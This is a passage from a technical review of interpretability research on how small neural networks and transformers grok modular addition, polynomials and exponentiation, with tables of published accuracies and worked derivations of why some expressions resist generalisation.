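| Saxena and colleagues | 16 | 257 | 99.8% | within 0.5% of the modulus |
| Saxena and colleagues | 128 | 974,269 | 93.3% | within 0.5% of the modulus |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 16 | 97 | 99.9% | exact |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 64 | 433 | 53.8% | exact |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 128 | 974,269 | 97.0% | within 5% of the modulus |

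The last column matters most at the largest modulus, where a 0.5% tolerance allows errors of up to 4,871 and a 5% tolerance allows errors of up to 48,713. Neither paper reports exact accuracy at that modulus.

Kikuchi and colleagues reached 97.0% with a million training examples. When they reran the method of Saxena and colleagues, it reached 9.5% with the same number of examples, which is chance level, and 93.9% with ten million. (Their abstract attributes these figures to 64 terms and a tenth of the data, but the results table lists them under 128 terms.) The rerun seems weaker than the original, which reached 97.4% within 1% of the modulus, also with ten million distinct examples. Which method does better also depends on the setup. For eight terms modulo 97, Kikuchi and colleagues tried 16 configurations, and their method did better in 14 of them. But the older method reached the highest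 accuracy, 98.5%, when trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), while the best result for their method was 92.5%.

Neither paper shows that these models add with waves. Most of the models receive each number as a point on a circle and return their answer as another point, so waves are built into the input and output, and finding them in the adjacent weights would prove little. Kikuchi and colleagues also trained models with an ordinary embedding table, which reached 99.4% exact accuracy for eight terms modulo 31. These models would be better to reverse-engineer, because any waves in them would have to be learned.

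The indirect evidence is mixed on whether the network rotates or sums first and subtracts multiples of p afterwards. Saxena and colleagues found that padding the examples with another fixed number worked about as well as padding them with zeros. At p = 257 they used 160, and 32 copies of 160 already add up to more than 19 times 257. Such padding is harmless to a network that rotates, since it only adds a fixed angle, but a network that sums first would have more multiples of p to subtract. However, the success of the auxiliary modulus fits a network that sums first better, because a larger modulus preserves more of the ordinary sum. One could distinguish the two by checking whether the hidden layers of a model with an ordinary embedding encode the full sum or only its remainder, and then altering that quantity to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

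## Polynomials that are additions after relabelling

Some polynomials reduce to addition after relabelling, just as a coefficient relabels one input of a sum and logarithms relabel both the inputs and the answer of a product. These polynomials have the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where g₁ and g₂ relabel the inputs and h relabels the answer. For example, x² + y² needs new labels only for the inputs, which are squared before being added, while (x + y)² needs them only for the answer, which is the square of an ordinary sum.

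Gromov gives weights for this general form. For a candidate answer q and a neuron with frequency k, set

A = 2πk·g₁(x)/p + φ₁, B = 2πk·g₂(y)/p + φ₂, C = 2πk·h⁻¹(q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂,

where h⁻¹(q) is the sum that leads to the answer q. As for addition, the neuron's weights are cos A, cos B and cos C, and they produce the same nine waves, because the algebra works for any labels. The one wave that survives peaks where g₁(x) + g₂(y) = h⁻¹(q). For x²+y² the output weights are therefore the same as for addition. For (x+y)² the input weights are the same, but h⁻¹ is ambiguous because most squares have two roots. (Results in this section that name no source are deductions, not published findings.)

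### How few tables have this form

If the sum is taken modulo p, each of the three functions is a list of p residues, so at most p^(3p) tables have this form. At p = 97, that is at most 97^291 (about 10^578) of the 97^9409 (about 10^18,693) possible tables. The true number is smaller because different lists can give the same table. For example, adding 1 to every entry of g₁ and shifting h to compensate leaves the table unchanged.

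The form is this restrictive only because the sum has few possible values and h has one entry for each. If the sum is instead x + py modulo p², h has as many entries as the table itself. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but the form explains little unless h is much smaller than the table.

Doshi and colleagues state the form with functions on the residues modulo p and count multiplication as a case of it, through logarithms. Strictly, multiplication doesn't fit, because logarithms add modulo p−1 and leave out 0. No other choice of labels can turn the full multiplication table into a sum modulo p either. The labels of the nonzero y must all differ, so the products 0·y take up p−1 different values of the sum, and the nonzero products need at least p−1 others. For p > 2, that is more than the p values available.

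A sum modulo 3(p−1) is enough to represent multiplication modulo p, including multiplication by 0. Each nonzero x gets the label 3·log x, and 0 gets the label 1. The sum of two labels is then divisible by 3 exactly when neither factor is 0, and h returns 0 for all other sums. At p = 97, h has 288 entries, about 3% of the size of the multiplication table. A network can handle 0 more easily with a separate neuron.

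### Sorting polynomials by hand

The table below lists the labels for six polynomials, where g is a primitive root and log is the logarithm to base g. The last column gives the lowest training fraction at which Furuta and colleagues' transformers grokked at p = 97. Furuta and colleagues tried no fraction below 0.3.

| Operation | g₁(x) | g₂(y) | Sum modulo | h(s) | Lowest fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
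| x²+y² | x² | y² | p | s | 0.3 |
| x²−y | x² | −y | p | s | 0.4 |
| (x+y)² | x | y | p | s² | 0.3 |
| (x+y)²+x+y | x | y | p | s²+s | 0.3 |
| xy+x+y | log(x+1) | log(y+1) | p−1 | gˢ−1 | 0.3 |
| xy+y | log(x+1) | log y | p−1 | gˢ | 0.5 |

The fourth polynomial, (x+y)²+x+y, is a relabelling of the third, (x+y)². Writing s for x+y and completing the square gives s²+s = (s+½)² − ¼. Modulo 97, ½ is 49 and ¼ is 73, so adding 73 to both inputs and to the answer turns the fourth polynomial into the third.

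The polynomial xy+x+y equals (x+1)(y+1)−1, so adding 1 to both inputs and to the answer turns it into multiplication. The number 96 then corresponds to 0, and any pair that contains 96 has the answer 96. Dropping 0 from the data, as is common for multiplication, would therefore remove an ordinary number and keep the exceptional one, 96. In xy+y = (x+1)y, the exceptional inputs are 96 in the first position and 0 in the second, and either one makes the answer 0.

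Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, use the same factorisation to find what corresponds to commutativity and associativity in xy+x+y. They argue that networks generalise by learning such symmetries, and measure how far a network's predictions differ on inputs that should give the same answer. Runs in which this difference fell below a characteristic level reached perfect test accuracy. The measure doesn't require choosing a Fourier basis, which makes it convenient for relabelled operations. But any network that answers every pair correctly will score well, so a good score doesn't show how the network computes its answers.

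A difference of one step in the table's training fractions is weak evidence that one operation is harder than another. Negating both inputs turns x²+y into x²−y, so they are the same task for a network whose inputs are arbitrary symbols, even if both inputs share an embedding. Yet Furuta and colleagues report that x²+y grokked at a training fraction of 0.3, while x²−y reached only 9.5% test accuracy there and grokked at 0.4. With three runs per setting, the difference is probably due to chance. Negation also turns xy+y into xy−y, and these two had similar results, with test accuracies of 6.1% and 5.6% at 0.3 and grokking at 0.5 for both.

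The gap between xy+x+y at 0.3 and xy+y at 0.5 is larger. It may arise because the shared embedding has to hold waves in both log x and log(x+1) for xy+y. But x³+2y also needs two sets of labels, and it grokked at 0.3.

### Whether x²+y² resists grokking

In experiments, networks readily grok the polynomial x²+y². Gromov's formula and a network he trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, both reach 100% accuracy on it. Furuta and colleagues report grokking at a training fraction of 0.3 for x²+y² and for sums of third to seventh powers. Some lists of operations that resist grokking nonetheless include x²+y², perhaps because it resembles x²+xy+y², which is much harder.

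Power and colleagues also included x²+y² modulo 97 in their comparison of operations. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 with four attention heads, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 1 and batches of at most 512 pairs. They plot accuracy for each operation but give no number for x²+y² in the text. They list it among the symmetric operations that tended to need less data. They give x³+xy²+y as an example of an operation that never generalised within their step limit.

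One network does fail on such a polynomial, because of how its inputs are encoded. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) gave a two-layer network each input x as the complex number ω^x, a fixed point on a circle, where ω = exp(2πi/97). The activation raises its input to the power k, and the target is ω raised to the answer. Trained on 40% of the pairs, the network failed on x²+y² for every k from 2 to 6 and every seed. Even its training accuracy stayed at chance.

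This is because the output can only combine k+1 waves, such as ω^(2x) or ω^(x+y) for k = 2. The target ω^(x²+y²) has equal energy in all 9,409 waves in x and y, so a network of any width can match less than 0.1% of that energy.

When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own complex number for each input, it learned x²+y² at every k and with every seed. It could then use ω^(x²) and ω^(y²), whose product is the target. An ordinary ReLU network with one-hot inputs also grokked the task. So the original network failed because it could not relabel its inputs.

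Multiplication failed even with learned inputs, and Kam and colleagues call it the irreducible obstruction. However, their setup fixes how the answer is encoded. A product needs waves in the logarithm of the answer, but the target ω^(xy) is a wave in the answer itself. If the target were a multiplicative character χ of xy, learned inputs would suffice, because χ(xy) = χ(x)χ(y). With the current encoding, (x+y)² should also fail, because ω^((x+y)²) contains the factor ω^(2xy).

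High test accuracy on x²+y² is weaker evidence that a network is adding than high test accuracy on x+y. Negating either input or swapping the two doesn't change the answer, so most pairs belong to a group of eight that share an answer. At a training fraction of 0.3, about 91% of test pairs share a group with at least one training pair. A network that had learned only these symmetries could answer all of those test pairs by recalling training answers. Placing each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set avoids this, as it does for swapped pairs.

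### Answers with more than one root

For (x+y)², Gromov's formula reaches only about 51% accuracy. It assigns each square q one of its two roots, r, so it matches the sum r but not −r. At p = 97, the chosen roots and 0 make up 49 of the 97 possible sums, or 50.5%, and answers that are correct by chance account for the remaining accuracy.

His trained network did better than the formula. In a plot of one output's activity over all input pairs, the formula produces two lines, because the pairs with a given sum modulo p form two diagonal segments. The trained network produces four lines, two for each root.

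Adding the missing root to the formula is straightforward. Let the weight to answer q be the sum of the waves for all its roots:

V(q) = Σ cos(2πks/p + φ₁ + φ₂), summed over all s with h(s) = q.

Answers with no root get weight 0. Each root contributes its own peak, so with enough neurons the output is highest at q = h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), whether or not h is invertible.

For p = 7 and inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 5, and its square, 25, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The table gives the scores using all three frequencies, without the unwanted waves. The one-root formula uses the smaller root of each square.

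| Candidate q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 0 | 1, 6 | 3, 4 | none | 2, 5 | none | none |
| One root | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both roots | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | **2.5** | 0 | 0 |

With one root, no candidate stands out, because the formula associates 4 with the sum 2 and not with 5. With both roots, 4 clearly scores highest. The inputs 5 and 4, whose sum is 2, give the same bottom row. The two-root readout also works for a sum of 0, where q = 0 scores 3 and no other candidate scores above 0. It is therefore right for all seven sums, compared with four for the one-root formula.

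Doshi and colleagues provide further evidence that trained networks use all the roots. After training on half the pairs, their networks reached 100% test accuracy on (4x+y²)³ and (5x³+2y⁴)² modulo 97. Every nonzero cube modulo 97 has three cube roots, so a formula that used only one root would reach only about 34% accuracy on the first polynomial.

With the second root included, the waves for r and −r add up to 2·cos(φ₁+φ₂)·cos(2πkr/p). The input phases no longer shift the output wave and only determine its strength and sign. A neuron whose input phases sum to a quarter turn contributes nothing. Gromov's histogram of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ would therefore not peak at 0 here, even in a network that follows the formula perfectly.

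### Why the spectra look like a mixture

Furuta and colleagues found that networks that grok polynomials show a "superposition" of the spectra of simpler operations. For x²+y², the embedding used all frequencies with a bias towards cosines, as in multiplication, while the neuron-logit map used only a few frequencies, as in addition. Relabelling the inputs explains both observations without any multiplication.

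The coefficient of a wave in x² at the additive frequency j is

Σ exp(2πi(kx² − jx)/p), summed over all x.

Completing the square factors out a term of magnitude 1 and leaves the sum of exp(2πik(x − j/2k)²/p) over all residues x. Shifting x by j/2k only reorders the residues, so the sum is the same for every j. It is a quadratic Gauss sum of magnitude √p, so the spectrum is as flat as that of a wave in the logarithm. Since x and −x have the same square, the sine terms cancel and only cosines remain. The answer is not relabelled, so the output weights have a sparse spectrum.

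For x²−y, both inputs share one embedding table. For the first input, the table needs waves in x², which are dense and contain only cosines. For the second, it needs plain waves, which are sparse. Consistent with this, Furuta and colleagues report an embedding that is both sparse and cosine-biased, along with a sparse neuron-logit map.

They also found that the parity of the exponent matters. In sums of powers, the cosine bias was stronger for even exponents, while odd exponents led to a larger drop in Fourier Frequency Density (FFD), the share of strengths above half the maximum. At p = 11 and k = 1, the additive strengths, taking the cosine and sine of the relabelled input together, are:

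| Additive frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave in x², cosines | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Wave in x², sines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave in x³, cosines | 3.28 | 2.51 | 1.79 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| Wave in x³, sines | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 4.95 |

An even power takes the same value at x and −x, so its waves contain no sines. An odd power changes sign when x does, and its waves contain as much energy in sines as in cosines in total. The two amounts can differ at a single frequency k, but they even out over several.

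The x³ strengths are also uneven. Only five of the ten exceed half the maximum of their kind, so the FFD is 0.5. For x², the FFD stays near 1 in a trained network because any leftover noise in the sines is measured against the largest sine strength. Fourth and sixth powers also have uneven cosines, but this affects only half of the strengths.

Powers of a sum reverse the pattern. The embedding is sparse and holds plain waves, while the output weights for (x+y)² hold waves in the roots of the answer. The spectrum of these weights is the sum of exp(2πi(ks − js²)/p) over all s, which again has size √p at every nonzero j. It has no built-in bias toward cosines, because q and −q have different roots. Furuta and colleagues found that the neuron-logit map for powers of sums kept a high FFD and a fairly even balance of sines and cosines.

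The embedding for (x+y)ⁿ was less balanced when n was even. For odd n the sign of the sum matters, so the network needs both sin(w(x+y)) and cos(w(x+y)), and computing the sine requires the sine and cosine of each input. For even n, the network needs only cos(w(x+y)), which equals cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy). The cosine product adds equally to the answers for x+y and x−y, while the sine product, with its minus sign, adds to the first and subtracts from the second. The two products can have unequal weights because a small amount of one can correct a large amount of the other. This shows how the network can work with an imbalanced embedding, but doesn't explain why training produces one.

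In a shifted product, x+1 replaces x. This turns the cosine at additive frequency j into a mixture of the cosine and sine at that frequency, with weights cos(2πj/p) and −sin(2πj/p). This fits Furuta and colleagues' finding that the embedding for xy+x+y resembles the one for multiplication but also contains sines.

For xy+y, they report that the FFD and the Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR), which compares sines with cosines, both fall, and they interpret this as features of addition and multiplication together. The shift from x to x+1 could produce these falls on its own. An embedding table made of equally strong waves in log x and log(x+1), all with even logarithmic frequencies, would have an FFD of 0.83 and an FCR of 0.56, compared with about 1 on both measures for untrained weights, even though it contains no plain additive waves. One could check this explanation by fitting the embedding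 with waves in log x and log(x+1) and seeing whether anything periodic in x remains.

Such a fit is harder to interpret for squares. The natural way to find waves in x² is to place each weight at position x² and leave the non-squares empty, but these gaps make waves of different frequencies overlap. At p = 97, a neuron with one perfect wave in x² then has only about half its energy at the right frequency, with the rest spread over all the others. This is below Nguyen's threshold of 85% at a single frequency, so the threshold has to be lower here than for multiplication.

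## Expressions that resist grokking

Networks learn x²+y² easily, but adding the cross term xy makes the task much harder. Power and colleagues included four polynomials of this harder kind in their original list of operations: x²+xy+y², x²+xy+y²+x, x³+xy and x³+xy²+y. None of them reduces to a single addition. (As before, results that name no source are deductions, not published findings.)

### The record

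Power and colleagues found that networks trained on x³+xy²+y did not generalise at any training fraction up to 95%. The networks memorised their training pairs as if the answers were random. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) reran the whole list with half of the pairs. The sums, differences, quotients and x²+y² grokked reliably, but the four polynomials did not. For three of the polynomials, the table compares these results with those of Gromov and of Furuta and colleagues; r is the training fraction.

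| Work | Network and limit | x²+xy+y² | x³+xy | x³+xy²+y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | two-layer transformer, 100,000 steps | plotted only | plotted only | fails up to r = 0.95 |
| Gromov | two-layer network, squaring activation | about 97% at r = 0.73, 100% only above 0.95 | not reported | at most 1% at r = 0.9 |
| Furuta and colleagues | one-layer transformer, 300,000 steps | groks from r = 0.8 | groks from r = 0.9 | never groks |
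| *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* | 50,000 epochs | fails at r = 0.5 | fails at r = 0.5 | fails at r = 0.5 |

These results are consistent, since nobody got any of the three to generalise by training on half the data or less. Gromov concluded that modular functions fall into three classes: those that networks learn easily, those that need a lot of data and training time, and those they cannot learn at all.

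Modulo 97, the remaining polynomial, x²+xy+y²+x, is x²+xy+y² with shifted inputs and an added constant. It equals u²+uv+v²+32, where u = x+33 and v = y+32. For a network with separate weights for each input, the two polynomials are the same task. Power and colleagues nonetheless found that their transformers needed more data for the version with the extra x. If that difference is more than chance, it probably arises because ignoring input order helps only with x²+xy+y², which is symmetric.

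### Why factoring is not the explanation

Furuta and colleagues attribute the failures to polynomials being "non-factorizable". Their transformers grokked (x+y)² and (x+y)²+x+y easily, but had trouble with x²+xy+y² and x²+xy+y²+x.

However, x²+xy+y² does factor modulo 97:

x²+xy+y² = (x − 35y)(x − 61y),

because 35 + 61 = 96, which is −1, and 35 × 61 = 2,135, which leaves a remainder of 1. The polynomial x³+xy factors even in ordinary algebra, as x(x²+y). By "factorizable" Furuta and colleagues mean built from powers of x+y or x−y, and such polynomials are easy because they are functions of a single sum. One could test whether factoring matters at all by repeating the experiment modulo 101, where x²+xy+y² has no factors.

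The expression x²+xy+y² cannot be written as h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), so relabelling cannot turn it into addition. Its table modulo 7 is enough to show this. As x runs from 0 to 6, the answers are 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 for y = 0 and 1, 3, 0, 6, 0, 3, 1 for y = 1. These two rows contain different numbers, whereas every row of an addition table modulo 7 contains the same numbers in a different order, and renaming the inputs and answers doesn't change that. Two values of x cannot share a label, because their columns would then be identical, and no two columns are. The same argument works for every prime above 3 and also rules out x³+xy and x³+xy²+y.

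Multiplication also fails this test, because its row for 0 contains only zeros, but it passes if 0 is left out. Leaving out a residue or two doesn't help x²+xy+y², because modulo 97 each row contains 49 different answers, and two rows with different values of y² share only about half of their answers.

The factored form needs two additions, x − 35y and x − 61y, followed by a multiplication. Completing the square gives a shorter route:

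x²+xy+y² = (x + 49y)² + (5y)² modulo 97.

Modulo 97, x²+xy+y² is the easy polynomial x²+y² with x+49y in place of x and 5y in place of y. Relabelling y as 5y adds no work, so the only extra step is the addition in x+49y, but the network has to square that sum before adding again. Similarly, x³+xy equals x(x²+y), which needs an addition and then a multiplication. As written, x³+xy²+y needs three steps that combine two quantities: multiply x by y, multiply xy+1 by y, and add x³.

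### The hypothesis and its paired test

Doshi and colleagues' weak hypothesis is that a two-layer network trained with common methods reaches 100% test accuracy if the polynomial has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)). Their strong hypothesis extends this to other standard architectures, including transformers. Both hypotheses give a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so neither rules out learning polynomials that lack this form. However, Doshi and colleagues also describe the form as a way to separate learnable polynomials from non-learnable ones.

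The rule was tested by adding a small term to each of three reducible polynomials. The networks had 5,000 neurons with squaring activation and trained on half of all pairs. All reached 100% training accuracy.

| Polynomial | Test accuracy modulo 97 | Test accuracy modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4x+y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x+y²)³ + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x+3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x+3y)⁴ − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
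| (5x³+2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³+2y⁴)² − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Random guessing would give about 1% accuracy modulo 97 and 4% modulo 23. The differences among the failures modulo 23 mean little because there are only about 265 test pairs, so 7.17% accuracy is 19 correct answers.

The network learns (2x+3y)⁴ perfectly but fails on (2x+3y)⁴ − x², because it has to subtract x² after raising a sum to the fourth power. Cross terms don't cause the failures, since expanding (2x+3y)⁴ gives several of them and the added term, −x², contains only one input.

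The three successes at each modulus support the hypothesis as stated. The failures are relevant only to its converse, that networks generalise only on reducible polynomials, and the 72.32% result doesn't look like a failure.

### How recalled answers can look like generalisation

The number 1 has three cube roots modulo 97 (1, 35 and 61), so x, 35x and 61x have the same cube. In (5x³+2y⁴)² − y, x appears only as x³, so the answer is the same for all three. A network that gives these three numbers the same weights can answer a test pair whenever the training set contains at least one of the other two numbers paired with the same y. With half the pairs in training, the chance of that is 75%. When x = 0, there are no other such pairs, so the expected accuracy is about 74%, close to the observed 72.32%.

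Modulo 23, every number has exactly one cube root, so no pair has a partner, and accuracy falls to chance. The network modulo 97 has probably learned that the first input matters only through its cube, and recalls memorised answers for the rest. One could check this by splitting the test pairs by whether they have a partner in the training set. Accuracy should be near 100% for those that do and near 1% for those that don't.

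Input pairs in other expressions have partners too, but these differ from the original pair in both inputs. For x²+xy+y², swapping the inputs or changing both signs leaves the answer the same, so most pairs have three partners. For x³+xy modulo 97, the partners of (x, y) are (35x, 61y) and (61x, 35y). The next table shows the accuracy a network would reach if it used these partners perfectly and nothing else.

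| Expression modulo 97 | Partners | r | Accuracy from recall | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5x³+2y⁴)² − y | 2 | 0.5 | 74% | 72.32% |
| (4x+y²)³ + xy | 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 2.27% |
| (2x+3y)⁴ − x² | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 3.93% |
| x²+xy+y² | 3 | 0.73 | 97.5% | about 97% |
| x²+xy+y² | 3 | 0.8 | 98.8% | groks |
| x³+xy | 2 | 0.9 | 99% | groks |
| x³+xy²+y | 0 | 0.9 | 1% | at most 1% |

Recall fits both of Gromov's figures for x²+xy+y². At r = 0.95, it would average less than one error on about 470 test pairs, so his network could have reached 100% this way. He also noticed that the test loss stayed well above the training loss and inferred that the network had not learned all the right features.

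Recall would also explain the thresholds that Furuta and colleagues found. If a run counts as grokked when its accuracy passes some mark between 97% and 98.5%, recall alone would be enough at r = 0.8 but not 0.7 for x²+xy+y², and at 0.9 but not 0.8 for x³+xy. They don't state the mark they used, and two thresholds measured in steps of 0.1 are not much evidence.

The second and third rows count against this explanation, because partners could have helped those networks a lot and did not. A network with separate weights can easily merge three values of x by copying a few numbers within one list, whereas a symmetry that changes both inputs requires the two lists to match each other. The squaring activation does make one such symmetry easy, since (u+v)² stays the same when u and v are both negated. But (2x+3y)⁴ − x² has this symmetry too, and the network reached only 3.93% on it. Perhaps half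 the data is too little to learn such a symmetry and 73% is enough.

Keeping partners on the same side of the train-test split, as suggested for x²+y², would show whether the network learned more than these symmetries. If accuracy on x²+xy+y² still reaches 97% at r = 0.73, the network must have done so. If accuracy collapses, the apparent successes at high training fractions were not evidence that networks can learn the polynomial.

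### A boundary or a gradient

Furuta and colleagues' transformers grokked reducible polynomials at training fractions as low as 0.3 to 0.5, but needed 0.8 for x²+xy+y² and 0.9 for x³+xy. No fraction is known to be enough for x³+xy²+y. Taken at face value, these results form a gradient. If the high-fraction results come from recall, though, the gradient partly measures how many partners each pair has, and there may be a sharper boundary between expressions whose rule a network finds and those whose rule it doesn't.

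Even then, the converse of the hypothesis can't be exactly right. The original list includes a mixed operation, x/y for odd y and x−y for even y, that is not a relabelled addition. In *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, networks still grok it reliably when trained on half the pairs. Recall can't explain this, because for any given y, different values of x always give different answers. The converse could be amended to allow operations that consist of two reducible ones, with y alone determining which applies. That seems fair, but it makes the rule less simple.

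Another counterexample has no such escape. Saxena and colleagues, who read the hypothesis as saying that networks can learn only reducible functions, trained transformers on functions of 16 inputs modulo 257 of the form

(a₁ʲ + a₂ʲ + … + a₁₆ʲ)² + a₁ᵏ.

The models reached more than 95% accuracy on an expression with 16 inputs. Small networks fail to learn the two-input version of this kind of expression, which is the square of a sum plus a function of one input. For example, x²+xy+y² has this structure because it equals (x+49y)² + 25y² modulo 97. The models could not have relied on recalling training examples with the same inputs in a different order, because the training set covers only about one in 10³¹ of the possible inputs.

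These models had more layers than the small networks, circular inputs and far more training examples. The accuracy figure may also somewhat overstate how often they were exactly right. If Saxena and colleagues used the same measure as for their sums, answers that are off by one count as correct. Still, guessing would score only about 1% by that measure, so the models clearly learned most of the function.

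The converse therefore doesn't hold for networks in general. Except for case distinctions, it is still a reasonable summary of the results for small networks trained on about half of a two-input table. Doshi and colleagues report that changing the hyperparameters did not qualitatively change the results of their paired tests. But none of the experiments covered here tried x³+xy²+y with a much larger modulus. That test would be worth running, because Gromov found that networks need a smaller fraction of the data as the modulus grows.

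### Networks that compute these expressions

An expression might resist grokking because the network has no weights that compute it. Doshi and colleagues show that weights exist for polynomials of this kind, by chaining their formulas for multiplication and addition. For a polynomial with three terms, the chain works as follows:

1. Three multiplication networks ("experts") of 500 neurons each receive x and y. Each computes one term without its coefficient, such as x⁴y, and returns a score for every residue.
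2. A softmax function turns each expert's scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of answer i is exp(βtᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βtⱼ) over all answers j, where tᵢ is the score of i and β is about 100.
3. An addition expert of 2,000 neurons, with cubic activation, receives the three lists of shares, multiplies the terms by their coefficients and adds them. The weights already contain the coefficients, so this takes no extra step.

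The softmax is necessary because the addition expert takes one-hot inputs. With 500 neurons, a multiplication expert gives the right answer a score of about 1 and each wrong answer a random score, typically about 0.09 above or below zero. Modulo 97 there are 96 wrong answers, and the square root of the sum of their squared scores is about 0.88, almost as large as the right answer's score. With β = 100, the softmax gives a wrong answer that scores 0.3 a share below 10⁻³⁰, but with β = 1 it would give the right answer a share of only about 3%.

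Doshi and colleagues tested the chain on these polynomials:

- 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³
- x⁵y³ + 4x²y + 5x²y³
- 7x⁴y⁴ + 2x³y² + 4x²y⁵

It got every pair right for all three, modulo 97 and modulo 23. They state that no standard network learns these polynomials by training.

Every term in these examples contains both inputs. The multiplication formula returns 0 whenever either input is 0, so it would be wrong for a term like x² when y is 0 but x isn't. The network doesn't need an expert for such terms, because it can relabel x as x² and pass the one-hot result straight to the addition expert. With that change, the chain also computes x²+xy+y², x³+xy and x³+xy²+y, using only one multiplication expert for each.

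The chain is deeper than the two-layer networks that fail, so it doesn't show that those networks could do the same, but a cruder construction does. It uses two neurons for each pair of inputs. For the pair (5, 4), one neuron adds 1 if x = 5 and 1 if y = 4, and the other adds 1 if x = 5 and subtracts 1 if y = 4. The difference between their squares is 4 for that pair and 0 for every other pair. Any table can be stored this way, which takes 18,818 neurons modulo 97. Trained networks come close to doing this with fewer neurons. The transformers of Power and colleagues memorised up to 95% of the table for x³+xy²+y.

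A network that lacks the expressive power for a task usually can't fit the training data either. For example, Kam and colleagues' network with fixed inputs stayed at chance training accuracy on x²+y². Here training accuracy reaches 100%, so the obstacle is finding the general solution.

A plausible reason is that the network is never trained on the intermediate results. Training the experts separately, which Doshi and colleagues suggest but did not try, would let each one learn from its own correct answers. An ordinary network receives only the final answer, so it has to find a useful intermediate quantity, such as x+49y, while learning how to use it. If this is the obstacle, a network also trained to output x+49y should learn x²+xy+y² from less data. Furuta and colleagues' finding that joint training with x²+y² and (x+y)² helps also supports this explanation, because x²+xy+y² is half their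 sum.

### Exponentiation

Raising a to the power b modulo a prime also looks like a task with two steps. For nonzero a and a primitive root g,

log(aᵇ) = b·log a modulo p−1,

so a network could take the logarithm of a and then multiply it by b. For example, modulo 7 with g = 3, the logarithm of 4 is 4. To compute 4⁵, multiply 5 by 4 to get 20, which is 2 modulo 6, and 3² = 2. Direct calculation agrees, since 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 2.

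Taking the discrete logarithm of a only relabels one input of a^b, and turning the result back into a residue only relabels the answer. For a network with separate one-hot inputs, exponentiation modulo p is therefore the same task as multiplication modulo p−1, if b runs from 0 to p−2 and a is never 0. Exponentiation is difficult because p−1 is composite for every prime p above 3, which makes it more like multiplication with a composite modulus than like x³+xy, where the network has to combine the inputs twice.

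Nguyen reports preliminary results in which a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ modulo 41. Nguyen believes this is the first time a transformer has learned the operation perfectly. The mechanism is still under investigation. The result is hard to judge without knowing what fraction of the table was used for training, because the table is quite repetitive. The answer is 1 for about 11% of pairs, and when b is 20, every nonzero a gives either 1 or −1.

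The modulus 41 is also an awkward choice for finding the mechanism, because it leads to multiplication modulo 40, and Chen and colleagues' account of composite multiplication excludes moduli divisible by 4. A modulus of 43 would lead to multiplication modulo 42, which is 2 × 3 × 7, and their classes and waves should apply once the values of a are in logarithmic order.

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, studied a version in which the modulus varies too. Their four-layer encoder-decoder transformer received a and b up to one million and a modulus c up to 100, all written as digits in base 1,000. The choice of training examples made a large difference:

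| Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| a and b uniform | 13.17% |
| a and b uniform, answers balanced | 28.14% |
| a and b log-uniform | 80.39% |
| a and b log-uniform, answers balanced | 79.16% |

A log-uniform distribution contains many more small numbers than a uniform one. Africa and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better balance of answers, but balancing the answers directly helped much less. Easy examples with small a and b probably matter more than the balance, as short sums did for Saxena and colleagues.

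Accuracy rose in jumps, which came at the same time for related moduli. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 went from about 20% to 100%. The Chinese remainder theorem suggests that once the model could compute powers modulo 23, it had little more to learn for the multiples of 23. An answer modulo 92, for example, is determined by its remainders modulo 4 and modulo 23, and the model had learned the modulus 4 within the first 100 epochs.

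The internal evidence is less informative about the algorithm. Africa and colleagues looked for clusters in the embeddings by primitive root, multiplicative order and other properties, and found no clear pattern. This doesn't rule out logarithms, because each modulus has its own logarithms, and a single table of number embeddings can't be ordered to match all of them.

They also found that the attention heads of the last decoder layer were enough to keep full accuracy on ordinary exponentiation, where aᵇ is smaller than c, so no reduction takes place. With c at most 100, however, only 15 such powers have both a and b above 1, and the model could have memorised them. A more informative test would fix c at 23, vary b, and check whether the model's internal state changes only with b modulo 22.

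## Testing whether two trained networks share a mechanism

The table lists five kinds of evidence about whether two trained networks solve their tasks in the same way, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Operations that have passed |
|---|---|---|
| A spectrum concentrated on few frequencies in the right basis | The weights contain the waves the mechanism needs | Addition, multiplication; subtraction (embedding); x²+y² (output weights) |
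| Neurons tuned to single frequencies | The waves reach the layer where the inputs meet | Addition, sums of several terms, multiplication |
| Agreement with explicit weights, phases included | Neurons combine their waves as the formula requires | Addition |
| Removal of the named frequencies, or of everything else | The scores depend on those frequencies and little else | Addition; subtraction in part |
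| Repetition over random seeds and primes | The mechanism is typical of such networks | Addition, multiplication |

Multiplication has a gap in the middle of the table, since nobody appears to have published a phase histogram or an ablation for it.

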